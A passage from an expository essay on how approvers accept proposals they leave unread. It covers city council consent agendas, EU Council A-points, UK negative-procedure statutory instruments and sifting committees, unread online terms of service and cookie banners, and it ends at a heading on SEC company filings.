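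Pulling an item is easy, but it takes up colleagues' time as well as the member's own. She also has to know which item to pull, often from little more than its title. Most of the common mistakes MRSC lists make this harder. Members don't go through the list beforehand, the descriptions are too vague to reveal a controversy, or the list is so long that members struggle to spot what needs separate attention. MRSC would keep the annual budget, audit reports and major policy decisions off consent lists. Not every council does the same, as Austin's billion-dollar bond ordinance shows.

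### Items that slipped through

The council of Sebastopol, California, had 27 items on its agenda for September 2, 2025, including 17 on the consent list. A member who had served since 2016 told the Sebastopol Times that it was the longest consent list she could recall. Members pulled a letter supporting a charity's funding application, a policy on flags and an item about a committee, and the council moved all three to the end of the evening. They left the changes to the city's immigration enforcement protocols on the list, and two members misunderstood those changes.

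The wording of that item explains much of the mistake. Its first sentence read as though the council would only receive a community group's recommendations, and only the second suggested that the council was approving amendments. The staff report didn't make clear that the group belonged to a coalition campaigning for sanctuary policies. Closer reading might have caught this, but the members who misread the item had seen it on the list and drawn a reasonable conclusion from its opening line. Members' right to pull an item from the consent agenda doesn't help when the description gives them no reason to use it.

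Jeremy Walsh, a newspaper editor in Pleasanton, California, needed two hours to read the staff reports on the 19 items originally on the city's consent list for April 19, 2022, or about six minutes per item. At that pace, reading the reports on the 49 items that Austin's council approved on consent in one meeting would take more than five hours, not counting the rest of the agenda.

Two of Pleasanton's 19 items came off the list. Staff postponed one, a contract worth up to $800,000 with a law firm whose management arm had recently hired the former city manager to lead it. The interim manager said members needed more information and that the hire had nothing to do with the delay. The other item was an extra $156,000 for a station where residents could collect recycled water. The council debated it separately and voted it down, so leaving it on the list would probably have produced a false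 approval. The remaining 17 items passed together, including a contract of nearly $1 million for a water system plan. We can't infer from one refusal how many of those 17 would have failed in a debate, because people tend to pull the items they already doubt.

Neither MRSC's guide nor the two newspaper accounts give counts, across many meetings, of the items that councils list, that members pull, and that councils later regret approving. MRSC suggests that councils review past minutes and treat frequent pulls as a sign that the criteria for listing items need work. Rare pulls are harder to interpret, since they could mean that staff choose the items well or that nobody reads the list.

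### Portland's draft criteria

In Portland, Oregon, the council president's office decides what goes on the consent list. A 2025 city resolution, *Outline decision-making criteria for the designation of Council meeting items*, would have the list include appointments to boards and commissions, routine administrative business the city needs to operate, and anything a council committee has approved unanimously, in consultation with that committee's chair. The resolution is non-binding by its own terms and leaves the president free to list other items. The Governance Committee took it up and continued it to another meeting.

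The requirement of a unanimous committee vote is the most useful of the three, because anyone can check it and it shows that some members had the item before them and none opposed it. "Routine" is much weaker, since whoever applies the word has already decided that the item needs no debate. The draft also doesn't list items that must stay off the consent agenda, such as contracts above a certain value, so it would not have prevented either problem in Sebastopol, where the item was obscure and the list was long.

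### How EU ministers adopt laws in bulk

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers pass EU laws, has used a similar test for decades. A proposal from the European Commission goes first to a working party of national officials and experts. If they agree completely, it goes onto the ministers' agenda as an *A-point*, an item for adoption without discussion. If they don't, it goes to a senior committee, usually Coreper, made up of the member states' ambassadors to the EU or their deputies. If the committee agrees, the proposal also becomes an A-point. It becomes a *B-point*, an item for discussion, only if the committee can't agree.

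Ministers adopt all the A-points together at the start of a meeting. Since nobody will discuss them, officials often put them on the agenda of whichever meeting comes next, so agriculture ministers may adopt an asylum law.

For years, researchers and textbooks repeated that ministers were involved in only 10 to 15% of the Council's decisions. The political scientist Frank Häge (2008), in *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?*, traced the figure to a 1997 book by Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace, who had openly labelled it hearsay. It apparently came from a member of Coreper. Häge replaced it with a count, following 180 binding laws that came into force in 2003 through the Council's agendas and documents. For each he recorded which level had settled the text and which was the highest level to have discussed it:

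| Level | Settled the text | Highest level to discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | 63 (35%) | 87 (48%) |
| Senior committees | 40 (22%) | 38 (21%) |
| Working parties | 77 (43%) | 55 (31%) |

Neither column perfectly measures who decided. A discussion among ministers may be only an exchange of views, and a working party that settles the last details may be completing a deal that ministers made earlier. Häge therefore gives a range and concludes that ministers played a major role in 35 to 48% of the laws.

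The formal record shows almost none of this. Ministers settled a law and formally adopted it at the same meeting in only four cases. In the other 59 that they settled, they reached a political agreement, lawyers and translators tidied the text, and the law came back later as an A-point. So 176 of the 180 laws passed in bulk, including 83 of the 87 that ministers had discussed. Someone who counted only the formal votes would conclude that ministers debated about 2% of their legislation. Several earlier studies relied on agendas and partly made this mistake, because a law that ministers had argued over in March and adopted in May appeared once as a discussion and once as an adoption without debate.

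Ministers never discussed the other 93 laws in Brussels, but officials from every member state had examined them. These officials act on instructions from their governments, and a proposal becomes an A-point only when they have reached agreement. Ministers who vote for A-points in bulk are therefore relying on scrutiny they have delegated. A city's consent list can also rest on earlier examination, but the staff who choose the items may also have written them. In the Council, the Commission writes the proposals, and officials who work for the ministers decide which ones become A-points.

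Delegation still gives officials real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and how much ministers lose depends on how closely they supervise their officials' instructions at home. Häge didn't measure this and suspected that it varied between countries and policy areas. His figures also overstate how much of the detail ministers decided, because he counted whole laws, and officials had usually resolved most of the issues in a law before ministers settled it.

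### Busier ministers decide a smaller share

Each policy area in the Council has its own ministers, who are short of time in their own way. Häge's data therefore allow a comparison between areas with few laws to pass and areas with many:

| Policy area | Laws in 2003 | Settled by ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Employment | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Justice and home affairs | 12 | 5 (42%) |
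| Environment | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| Transport | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| Competition | 26 | 7 (27%) |
| Economic and financial affairs | 34 | 7 (21%) |
| Agriculture | 45 | 12 (27%) |

Ministers settled 62% of the laws in the five areas with the fewest laws, and 25% in the three areas with the most. Agriculture had more than eleven times as many laws as education, but its ministers settled only four times as many. Häge fitted a line through the eight areas and found that the ministers' share was 1.4 percentage points lower for each additional law. He left out general and external affairs because his sample missed most of the important decisions there.

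Häge offers ministers' limited time as one explanation for this pattern, which would arise if their attention doesn't grow with the workload. Another is that member states accepted the EU's authority over some fields long ago but still dispute whether it should legislate in others, so ministers have more to argue about in the disputed fields. A reviewer of his article suggested a third explanation, that ministers have to meet at least once every six months, so officials in a quiet field need to find them something worth meeting about. One year of data on eight areas is too little to distinguish these explanations.

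The figures are also old. The EU had 15 members in 2003 and has 27 now. In 2006, Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace replaced their hearsay estimate with a count of agendas from the last quarter of 2004. Häge recalculated the ministers' share from that count as 34%, close to his own 35%, although their method differs from his and tends to understate the role of ministers.

### Regulations that stand unless Parliament objects

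In the United Kingdom, an Act of Parliament often leaves the detail to ministers, who fill it in through *statutory instruments*, which are regulations and orders with the force of law. The Act also sets how Parliament checks these instruments. Under the *affirmative procedure*, both the House of Commons and the House of Lords must normally vote to approve an instrument. The *negative procedure* requires no approval vote. In its usual version, "made negative", the minister signs the instrument into law and lays it before Parliament, and it stays in force unless either House votes within 40 days to annul it. Breaks of more than four days in Parliament's sittings don't count towards the 40.

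A motion to annul an instrument is called a *prayer* because it asks for an address praying that the monarch annul it. In the Commons, MPs table it as an Early Day Motion, which has no date set for debate. The instrument may already be in force by then. By convention, ministers need only lay a negative instrument 21 days before it takes effect, and Matthew England (2024), in *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*, found two that took effect before ministers laid them, both about a proposed takeover of the Telegraph newspaper.

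Most of what Parliament receives comes this way. Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, counted 904 made negative instruments in the session of 2019–21, or 65% of all those laid. In the first six months of the 2023–24 session, the number was 270 out of 459. MPs challenge very few of them, as figures from the House of Commons' *Sessional Returns* and from Fowler (2023), in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*, show:

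| Session | Negative instruments laid | MPs tabled a motion against | Commons debated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 537 | 21 | 5 |
| 2019–21 | 904 | 13 | 8 |
| 2021–22 | not given | 7 | 2 |
| 2022–23, to mid-March | not given | 8 | 1 |

The 2016–17 total is slightly broader than the 2019–21 total because it includes drafts, Northern Ireland instruments and some official papers. In both sessions, MPs left more than 95% of the instruments unchallenged.

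Successful objections are rarer still. In *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, an article for the Hansard Society, Fox and Fowler (2021) found that MPs had rejected six made negative instruments since the Statutory Instruments Act of 1946. Four of the rejections came in 1951, one in 1953 and the last in 1979. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, cites a wider count covering both Houses and every procedure, which found 16 rejections among more than 169,000 instruments since 1950. That total includes many instruments over which Parliament has no say, so it exaggerates how much Parliament rubber-stamps. Of the 3,000 to 3,500 instruments that ministers made each year in the two decades before 2015, only about 1,200 were open to parliamentary scrutiny. Counting only those open to scrutiny might raise the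 rejection rate from about one in 10,000 to about three in 10,000.

### MPs who object and still lose

These figures may reflect MPs' limited power to block instruments rather than the failure to read them that the accept-or-refuse model predicts when bad proposals are rare and attention is scarce. Even MPs who read an instrument and oppose it can seldom stop it, because government business takes priority in the Commons and ministers decide whether and when to hold a debate. UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, an official guide for members, says that a prayer from a backbencher is unlikely to be debated unless many other MPs have signed it.

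Even a motion that many MPs sign may not lead to a debate. In early 2023, 20 MPs signed a motion against regulations on trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and 52 MPs from five parties signed one against an order that blocked a Scottish bill on gender recognition. The 40 days ran out without a Commons debate on either instrument, although MPs held an emergency debate on the decision behind the Scottish order. Fowler found that between the start of the 2019 Parliament and March 2023, the Commons debated only one negative instrument where the Leader of the Opposition hadn't signed the motion.

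Ministers can also schedule a debate too late. The Commons debated eight negative instruments in 2019–21, five of them after the 40 days had expired and three of those in the last week of the session. After the 40 days, MPs can only call for the instrument to be revoked, and no vote has tested whether ministers would have to comply. Some debates take place in a temporary committee of 16 to 18 MPs, whom party managers effectively choose. The committee votes only on a motion that it "has considered" the instrument. MPs who oppose the instrument can vote against that motion, but defeating the government wouldn't affect the law.

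The government's majority, like the timetable, makes annulment difficult. The ministers who make an instrument normally have the support of most MPs, so annulment needs some of their own side to rebel or stay away. Four of the six successful prayers came in 1951, and for most of that year the government had a majority of about five.

The government controls the timetable in the Commons but not in the Lords, so comparing the two gives a partial test of how much that control matters. In 2019–21, the Lords debated motions on 16 made negative instruments, twice as many as the Commons. The comparison isn't exact, because peers can also table motions that criticise an instrument without rejecting it, and MPs have no equivalent. Even so, more than 98% of the 904 instruments went undebated in the Lords. Control of the timetable therefore explains why some contested instruments were never debated,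 but it can't be the main reason most instruments passed without debate.

Peers also have reason for restraint, because an approver who uses a veto may have it weakened. In 2015 the Lords voted to delay a draft instrument that would have cut tax credits, and the government abandoned the policy. The government also commissioned a review, which recommended letting the Commons insist on an instrument after the Lords had asked for it to be reconsidered.

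Lack of power and lack of attention also reinforce each other. In the accept-or-refuse model, an MP who expects to lose every vote on a regulation gains nothing by reading it closely, although she might still read it to embarrass a minister or help a constituent. The government's control is therefore part of the reason there are so few prayers. Giving such an MP more time or better summaries would do little, but a real chance of winning might make her read.

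### What a compulsory vote adds

Requiring a vote changes the default from acceptance to refusal, but debates on affirmative instruments, which need a vote, were typically shorter than debates on negative ones in 2019–21. Vangimalla and West measured the length of every debate on delegated legislation in that period. The median Commons debate lasted 20 minutes for affirmative instruments and 70 minutes for made negative ones. In the Lords, the medians were 46 and 76 minutes. The Commons spent ten minutes or less on 37 of its affirmative debates, while its shortest debate on a negative instrument took about 25 minutes.

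Members had chosen to debate the negative instruments and had to debate the others, so the gap mainly reflects which instruments someone cared about. It's still evidence about attention. When a rule requires a debate on every item of a certain type, many of the debates are brief, and time goes to items nobody is worried about. The parent Act, which may be decades old, determines which instruments must be debated.

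Affirmative instruments can also pass in bulk. Parallel Parliament's *Delegated Legislation* (2026) records that on April 28, 2026, the deputy speaker, with the leave of the House, put five motions to the Commons together. They covered subjects as different as income tax for the Glasgow Commonwealth Games, chemical safety and offshore wind, and the Commons voted on them without debate. Such votes usually follow a debate in a temporary committee. In 2016–17, committees considered 150 affirmative instruments, and the House then voted on nearly as many without further discussion.

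### Committees that read every instrument

Much of the reading takes place outside the debates. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which has members from both Houses and its own legal staff, examines almost every general instrument for technical quality but not for policy. According to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* (April 2026), the committee examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session and reported 138 of them to Parliament. Its most common reasons were a failure to follow proper legislative practice (52 cases), defective drafting (49), a need for explanation (26) and doubt about whether the minister had the power to make the instrument (21). Excluding the 18 instruments it reported only to obtain an explanation, the committee found faults worth reporting in about one in eleven.

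One in eleven instruments has a technical fault, which the annulment record doesn't reveal because the Commons has annulled none since 1979. But these faults don't make the instruments false approvals. With very few exceptions, Parliament can only accept or reject an instrument whole, and an MP who knows about a badly drafted clause may still prefer the regulation to nothing. Ministers can then correct it with another instrument. The Constitution Committee thought this put too much trust in ministers. Without a real risk of defeat or a power to amend, it wrote in its UK Parliament report, Parliament "is doing little more than rubber-stamping" the government's instruments.

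All but one of the 138 instruments came under the negative procedure or no parliamentary procedure. This is partly because departments routinely send affirmative drafts to the committee's lawyers before laying them, and the lawyers can get faults corrected in private, so the difference does not simply reflect better drafting. A negative instrument may already be law when the committee examines it. In 2016 the committee found a drafting error in housing regulations two weeks after they had come into force.

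The two Houses scrutinise policy less evenly. According to its *Sixth Report*, the Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee has to scrutinise every instrument that ministers lay before both Houses and that either could debate. In Procedure Browser, a database of parliamentary business, *Considered by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC)* listed 6,596 instruments by June 2026. A copy of the same database's *No comment by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC)*, whose newest entries date from February 2026, listed 3,696 on which the committee had raised no concerns. The Commons has no equivalent committee for policy across all instruments, so MPs rely on peers, campaigners or their own reading to find the important ones.

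### The sifting committees

Brexit led Parliament to add a check on the choice of procedure. Ministers needed hundreds of instruments to adapt EU law. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, a minister who wanted to use the negative procedure for certain powers first had to submit a draft for *sifting*. A committee in each House had ten sitting days to decide whether to recommend the affirmative procedure instead. The minister could refuse the recommendation but had to explain why. The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 applied the same arrangement to some of its powers.

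Sifting committees work a little like a council member who can pull items from a consent agenda, except that someone has to look at every item on the minister's list. By mid-November 2018, the Commons committee had considered 68 drafts and recommended upgrading 11, and the Lords committee had considered 61 and recommended upgrading six. Ministers had accepted ten of those 17 recommendations, rejected none and not yet answered the other seven.

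The Commons committee sat until the dissolution of Parliament in May 2024. UK Parliament's *European Statutory Instruments Committee (ESIC) recommended the instrument should follow the affirmative procedure* lists 57 drafts that the committee recommended moving to this procedure, which requires an active vote. Procedure Browser's *Committee sifting period ends* lists 422 sifting periods, a few of them after the dissolution, so the committee asked for a vote on about one draft in seven.

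That is a far higher rate of intervention than the 1 to 4% of negative instruments that MPs table prayers against. Part of the difference may be due to the subject, since instruments rewriting EU law during Brexit were more contentious than the average regulation. But the procedure also made intervening easier. Members were responsible for checking each draft and could act without asking the government for debating time, and ministers took their advice, at least in the early months.

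The committees did much less sifting under the 2023 Act. Matthew England counted 25 instruments that ministers had laid under it by May 8, 2024, and the committees had recommended an upgrade for only one. Most of the 25 had to go through the affirmative procedure anyway, so there were few to sift.

The Commons and Lords committees don't always agree on which instruments deserve a vote. The Hansard Society noted in *EU (Withdrawal) Act SIs* that each would set its own criteria. A UK Parliament record from November 27, 2018, shows the Commons committee recommending the affirmative procedure for an instrument that the Lords committee was content to leave under the negative procedure. Such disagreement makes it more likely that someone catches a problem, because a recommendation from either House is enough to put the question to the minister.

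An upgrade doesn't achieve very much, though. The Commons typically debates the instrument for about 20 minutes, can't amend it, and then holds a vote that the government will almost certainly win. Sifting improves Parliament's choice of what to examine but doesn't make rejection more likely.

### Reforms up to 2026

The Hansard Society has proposed extending sifting to all instruments. Under the plan that Fowler described in 2023, a joint committee of both Houses would sort each instrument when ministers laid it, regardless of what the parent Act said. The committee would separate instruments that needed no further attention from the rest, which would need Parliament's active approval. In the Commons, these would go to permanent committees, each covering a group of departments, which could question ministers and debate amendable motions. The changes respond to the weaknesses in sifting by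 letting the members who examine an instrument do more than say yes or no, but the government would keep its majority.

None of this has replaced the existing system. The Hansard Society (2025) argued in evidence to the Commons' Modernisation Committee that better scrutiny of delegated legislation should be the committee's top priority for procedural reform. A private member's bill from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Thomas of Gresford would allow Parliament to amend instruments conditionally. It passed from the Lords to the Commons in July 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill*.

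Sifting has continued since the Commons committee closed in 2024, and the committees that shadow government departments now share the work. The Transport Committee's *Sifting of proposed negative Statutory instruments* (2026) appeared in February, and according to a UK Parliament record, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed in March that an instrument should stay under the negative procedure. A departmental committee knows its subject better than a general one, but it has to fit sifting in among its inquiries.

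Westminster Brief's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026) records that on April 23, 2026, the Lords also considered a recommendation to add a Tuesday sitting of up to three hours for delegated legislation alone, in a committee that meets outside the main chamber. At the 2019–21 median of 46 minutes for an affirmative debate, three hours would fit about four more debates a week. In the 2023–24 session, ministers laid an average of 18 instruments a week.

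## Terms of service accepted with a click

Someone installing an app must accept the company's terms or do without the app, whereas an MP who dislikes a regulation can table a motion against it, though these motions rarely have any effect. American law generally holds users who click "I agree" to a contract's reasonable terms, whether or not they read them. In 1960, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called this kind of agreement to unread terms "blanket assent".

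With terms of service, the user is the approver and the contract is the proposal. The formal default is refusal, because no contract exists until the user clicks. But nearly everyone seems to click without reading, and this habit makes acceptance the default in practice.

### How few people open the licence

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 potential buyers opened the end-user licence agreement, the contract that governs the use of the software, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

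In an earlier version of the study, with 66 companies, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used a research firm's record of every page that a panel of American households visited in January 2007 and how long they stayed on it. The data didn't show who was shopping, so the researchers tried three definitions of a shopper: someone who visited at least two pages of a company's site, someone who visited at least five, and someone who started a payment. Under all three definitions, only 0.1% to 0.2% of shoppers opened a licence. The researchers counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for more than a second as a reader, so the true share of readers was probably even lower.

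The study excluded companies that made buyers agree to the licence during checkout, so its figure describes people who could have looked up the licence and didn't. The figure is also nearly twenty years old. The few who did look behaved roughly as rational inattention predicts. They opened licences more often when the seller was small or gave its software away, which can be a reason for suspicion, and less often when the seller was a large company with a reputation to protect.

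### A site that asked for a first-born child

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 undergraduates to sign up. Students could join at once, agreeing to the privacy policy without seeing it, or open the policy first. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which included one clause letting NameDrop share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency and another requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the students, 98% missed these clauses.

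*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a similar test that the same researchers ran in June 2017 on 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time users had to agree to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery themselves. The researchers moved the data-sharing clause to the privacy policy and added another that let NameDrop switch on a user's camera and microphone.

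| | Students | Adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 78% |
| Average time on the privacy policy, if opened | 73 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Median time on the terms of service | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Time needed to read the terms | 15–17 minutes | 16–27 minutes |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83% |

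The older adults refused more often, but apparently not because they read more closely. Of the 112 who opened the privacy policy, 43 refused it. When the researchers asked about concerns, only one participant mentioned the camera clause and nobody mentioned the NSA. Those who refused hadn't spent significantly longer on either document than those who agreed. Some may have refused because they distrusted the site, without examining the documents any more closely. Among the students, by contrast, those who refused the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed.

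The participants also described their habits inaccurately. The older adults reported spending more than 16 minutes on Facebook's and Instagram's privacy policies when they signed up, about fourteen times as long as those who opened NameDrop's policy spent on it.

### What a fictitious site can't show

Neither group is a fair sample of internet users, since the first consisted of undergraduates and the second was a paid survey panel, three-quarters of whom were women. The low stakes are a bigger problem. The researchers told the older participants that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, and the survey continued whether they agreed or refused. A careful person might read a real contract and still skip this one, because they wouldn't expect a university survey to do them serious harm.

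The count of missed clauses is also uncertain, because the researchers in the second study inferred that anyone who didn't raise the kidney clause as a concern had missed it. Only four people raised it, but others may have seen it, taken it for a joke and written nothing. The reading times are stronger evidence of inattention, since half the participants left a document that takes at least 16 minutes to read within about 32 seconds.

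The software company PC Pitstop had run a similar test on real users, with a reward instead of a threat. A clause in its licence offered "special consideration", possibly including money, to a limited number of users who read it and got in touch. *The No-Reading Problem* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) reports that four months passed before someone claimed the $1,000 prize. Users had something to gain by reading, though the clause was vague about how much.

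### When not reading makes sense

Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor estimated in 2008 that Americans would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, if they read each policy once a year. They estimated that the average policy took about ten minutes to read. Some policies are now much longer. NameDrop's, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch adapted from LinkedIn's, had 7,727 words and would take about 31 minutes at the same reading speed.

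The case for not reading is also strong for a single contract. Suppose the terms take 16 minutes to read and the user values an hour at $15, so reading costs $4. If one contract in a thousand contains a term that would make the user reject it, reading is worthwhile only if avoiding that contract is worth more than $4,000. This assumes that the user would understand the contract, which is optimistic.

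Users also can't bargain over the terms, so reading them rarely changes what they do. If all their friends are on the service, or its rivals have similar terms, many users would accept even after reading every word, so their acceptances aren't false approvals, however bad the terms are.

Courts reduce the risk further by refusing to enforce some terms. Under the American doctrine of *unconscionability*, a judge can strike out a term if the buyer had no meaningful chance to agree to it and it is so one-sided that it would shock an informed buyer. A demand for a child or a kidney would clearly fail this test. Since the worst terms can't take effect, signing a contract unread is less dangerous, and there is less reason to read it. The clauses that made the NameDrop studies famous would therefore do a real user the least harm. The data-sharing clause is more worrying, because a court might enforce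 it, and users might never learn that it was the reason they were refused a loan or a job.

This protection depends on someone going to court, and few people sue over a small loss unless they can sue as a group. In 2007 a California appeal court struck down a phone company's ban on class actions, reasoning that consumers have little incentive to study contracts for cheap goods. In 2011 the US Supreme Court made such bans much harder to challenge in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*.

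People may also skip a contract because they are mistaken about what is in it. Bakos and colleagues cite a study of 100 publishers of top-selling software, most of which promised a warranty on their websites but disclaimed it in the licence. A buyer who assumes the licence matches the advertisement will often be wrong, though usually about something small.

The same clause on data sharing may appear in hundreds of contracts, so learning once what it permits is worth far more than the $4 calculation suggests. Not reading is therefore easier to defend for one contract than for all of them together. Reading each contract in full is a poor way to learn what the clause permits, but users have few better ways.

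### Can a few careful readers protect everyone?

Most buyers may not need to read the terms, because a minority of careful buyers can discipline sellers on everyone's behalf, as Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979. A seller that can't tell who reads the terms has to offer everyone the same ones, and it loses the careful buyers if those terms are bad. This *informed-minority* argument became a standard reason not to regulate consumer contracts. Judge Frank Easterbrook used similar reasoning in 1996 when he enforced a restriction in a software licence, writing that competition among vendors protects consumers.

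The argument depends on what share of buyers read the licence. Suppose a seller earns $30 on each copy of a program and could add a term that buyers want, such as free support. If a share *s* of buyers reads the licence and leaves when the term is missing, omitting it loses the seller an average of *s* × $30 per potential buyer. The seller gains by including the term only if it costs less than that. The limit is $10 a copy if a third of buyers read the licence, as in one of Schwartz and Wilde's examples, and six cents if 0.2% do.

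Bakos and colleagues made this comparison for maintenance and support, using an estimate of the cost of providing them. They assumed that every reader would leave if the licence didn't include them, and found that the seller would still do better to leave them out and lose all the readers. They thought this would probably hold even with ten to a hundred times as many readers, or up to about a fifth of all shoppers.

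The argument has other weak points. The law professor Victor Goldberg questioned whether sellers would cater to readers if they could gain more by exploiting everyone else. The scholar Clayton Gillette pointed out that readers may want different terms than other buyers do. Someone who reads a licence for its rules on commercial use, for example, may not care about its privacy clauses.

Florencia Marotta-Wurgler studied 647 online software licences and found that almost all were worse for buyers than the rules that would apply without a contract, but not all were as harsh as the law allows. Sellers may offer milder terms to protect their reputations, or because they expect customers to come back. Some impose strict terms on everyone and relax them for customers with a reasonable complaint. Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law Magazine that the informed-minority argument doesn't hold "in this market",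 and called for studies of other markets.

### Making the terms easier to find

Lawmakers have often responded to unread contracts by requiring sellers to disclose them better. The US Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 requires sellers who give warranties to write them clearly and make them available before purchase. In 2009 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model rules, approved principles that called on software sellers to post their licences on their websites.

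Marotta-Wurgler followed 47,399 households across 81 online software retailers, some of which displayed their licences more prominently than others. Prominence had almost no effect on how many shoppers read the licences. The few who did read them were as likely to buy when the contract was one-sided as when it was fair, so they put little pressure on sellers. In a separate study of more than 500 software contracts, she found that the ones buyers could see only after paying were no worse than the ones available beforehand.

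These results make sense if the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding a contract. Bakos and colleagues concluded that it is, because comparing sellers online is easy. Moving a long document one click closer saves a few seconds, while reading it takes a quarter of an hour.

Shortening the text may do more. In a 2013 experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80% of the 64 people who saw a tick box and a link to the privacy policy ticked the box without opening the link. Another group saw a 451-word policy on the screen and looked at it for close to a minute, about half the time needed to read it in full. A single number can be even easier to read. After the US Truth in Lending Act required lenders to state interest rates in a standard form, the share of families who accurately estimated the rate on their loans rose from 14% to 21%. The gain was modest, and it concerned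 loans that people already had, so it doesn't show that they chose better ones.

### Cookie banners

Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, and some let companies track people from site to site. EU rules require websites to get consent before using cookies that aren't necessary for the service. According to Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit*, websites in Austria can't use pre-ticked boxes or treat continued browsing as consent, and they have to make refusing as easy as accepting. Refusal is therefore the legal default for a visitor who ignores the banner.

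GDPR Local's *Cookie Banner Reform* cites research by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, suggesting that only 3% to 10% of users want companies to track them, while banner design pushes consent rates up to 90%. If 90% consent and at most 10% want tracking, at least 80 of every 100 visitors would be accepting something they don't want. The true number of false approvals could be much lower, because the figures come second-hand from a campaign group, 90% is the top of the range, and people who dislike tracking may still accept it in exchange for a free newspaper.

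Cookie banners differ from software licences because someone who has already decided against tracking has nothing to learn from the next banner, but still has to refuse it. The burden is the effort of repeating the same answer, which Euronews (2026) calls "cookie fatigue". If accepting takes one click and refusing takes three, a tired visitor will often accept. Even someone who means to refuse, but accepts by mistake one time in ten, has a 27% chance of accepting at least once in three requests. The permission prompts of AI coding agents create a similar problem.

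### One choice for every site

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people answer consent requests once, through an automatic signal sent, for example, by their browser. Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would have required websites to obey the signal. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it would also have required browser makers, except small and medium-sized companies, to build the signal into their browsers. A site that had received an answer would have had to wait six months before asking the same question again.

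With the waiting period alone, someone who regularly uses 50 sites could still face 100 requests a year, or 150 if sites had to wait only four months. With the signal, one decision could cover all of them, so it would be worth a few minutes' thought, although many people may never open the settings. If browser users keep a preselected answer as readily as Caplin and Martin's students did, the company that chooses the initial setting will decide for many of them.

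Several US states, including California, Colorado and Connecticut, have already adopted a standing choice of this sort, a setting called the Global Privacy Control. *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU*, an IAPP article in favour of Article 88b, reports that at least 385,000 websites now implement it. That figure counts the sites that can receive the signal and doesn't measure how many people send it.

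Businesses that depend on advertising or customer data objected to the EU plan. Bertelsmann, a German media group, warned in its position paper *Digital Omnibus* that the proposals would threaten the funding of digital media and strengthen large technology companies that control access to users. But PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that Google, which makes the Chrome browser, played a central role in lobbying against the signal. Google presumably expected to lose more in advertising than it would gain from controlling the setting.

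Greece's e-commerce association doubts that a general browser setting can meet the EU data protection requirement that consent be specific and informed, according to newmoney's *Ο GR.EC.A. στηρίζει την ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για τη διαγραφή του άρθρου 88b*. This is a good argument against letting a setting accept tracking on every site, but a much weaker one against letting it refuse, because nobody needs to be informed about a particular site to refuse tracking everywhere.

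### Where the EU proposal stands

The Council of the European Union removed Article 88b from its draft in June 2026. In September a coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics asked EU legislators to keep it, according to MLex's *Privacy, consumer groups call for end to cookie banners* (2026). The coalition included noyb and the consumer organisation BEUC, which had told national governments in an earlier letter that the signal was one of the few measures in the package that would really simplify things for consumers (BEUC, 2026).

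The Council adopted its negotiating position on October 21 without the browser-based setting, which the law firm Lewis Silkin confirmed on November 10 was gone entirely (*Digital Rulebook*, 2026). The Council would keep the existing consent rules and let people refuse with one click. Sites would have to wait at least four months before asking again. Germany wanted three months and voted against the position, as did Austria and Estonia, according to Netzpolitik's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

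The Council also wants to reduce the number of banners by requiring consent less often. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists the additional exemptions, which include cookies for measuring audiences and for keeping a device secure. Kosmo notes that the draft limits how companies can reuse and combine audience data. The exemptions would spare users some pointless clicks, but they would change the default for those cookies from refusal to acceptance, whereas the browser signal would have sent each site the user's own choice.

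The European Parliament could still restore Article 88b. It expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a common text with the Council. Under these plans, EU users have no standing choice that websites must obey, and no date has been set for introducing one.

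## Company filings at the US securities regulator

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a *registration statement* with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, finances and risks. The SEC's staff check whether the document is complete and accurate, and can hold up the sale until the company has answered their questions. They don't judge whether the shares are worth buying. Investors can use the same document, and the reports that follow it, to decide whether to buy shares or sell those they hold. The SEC and investors are therefore both approvers, and both leave many filings unread.

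### A favourable default that companies give up

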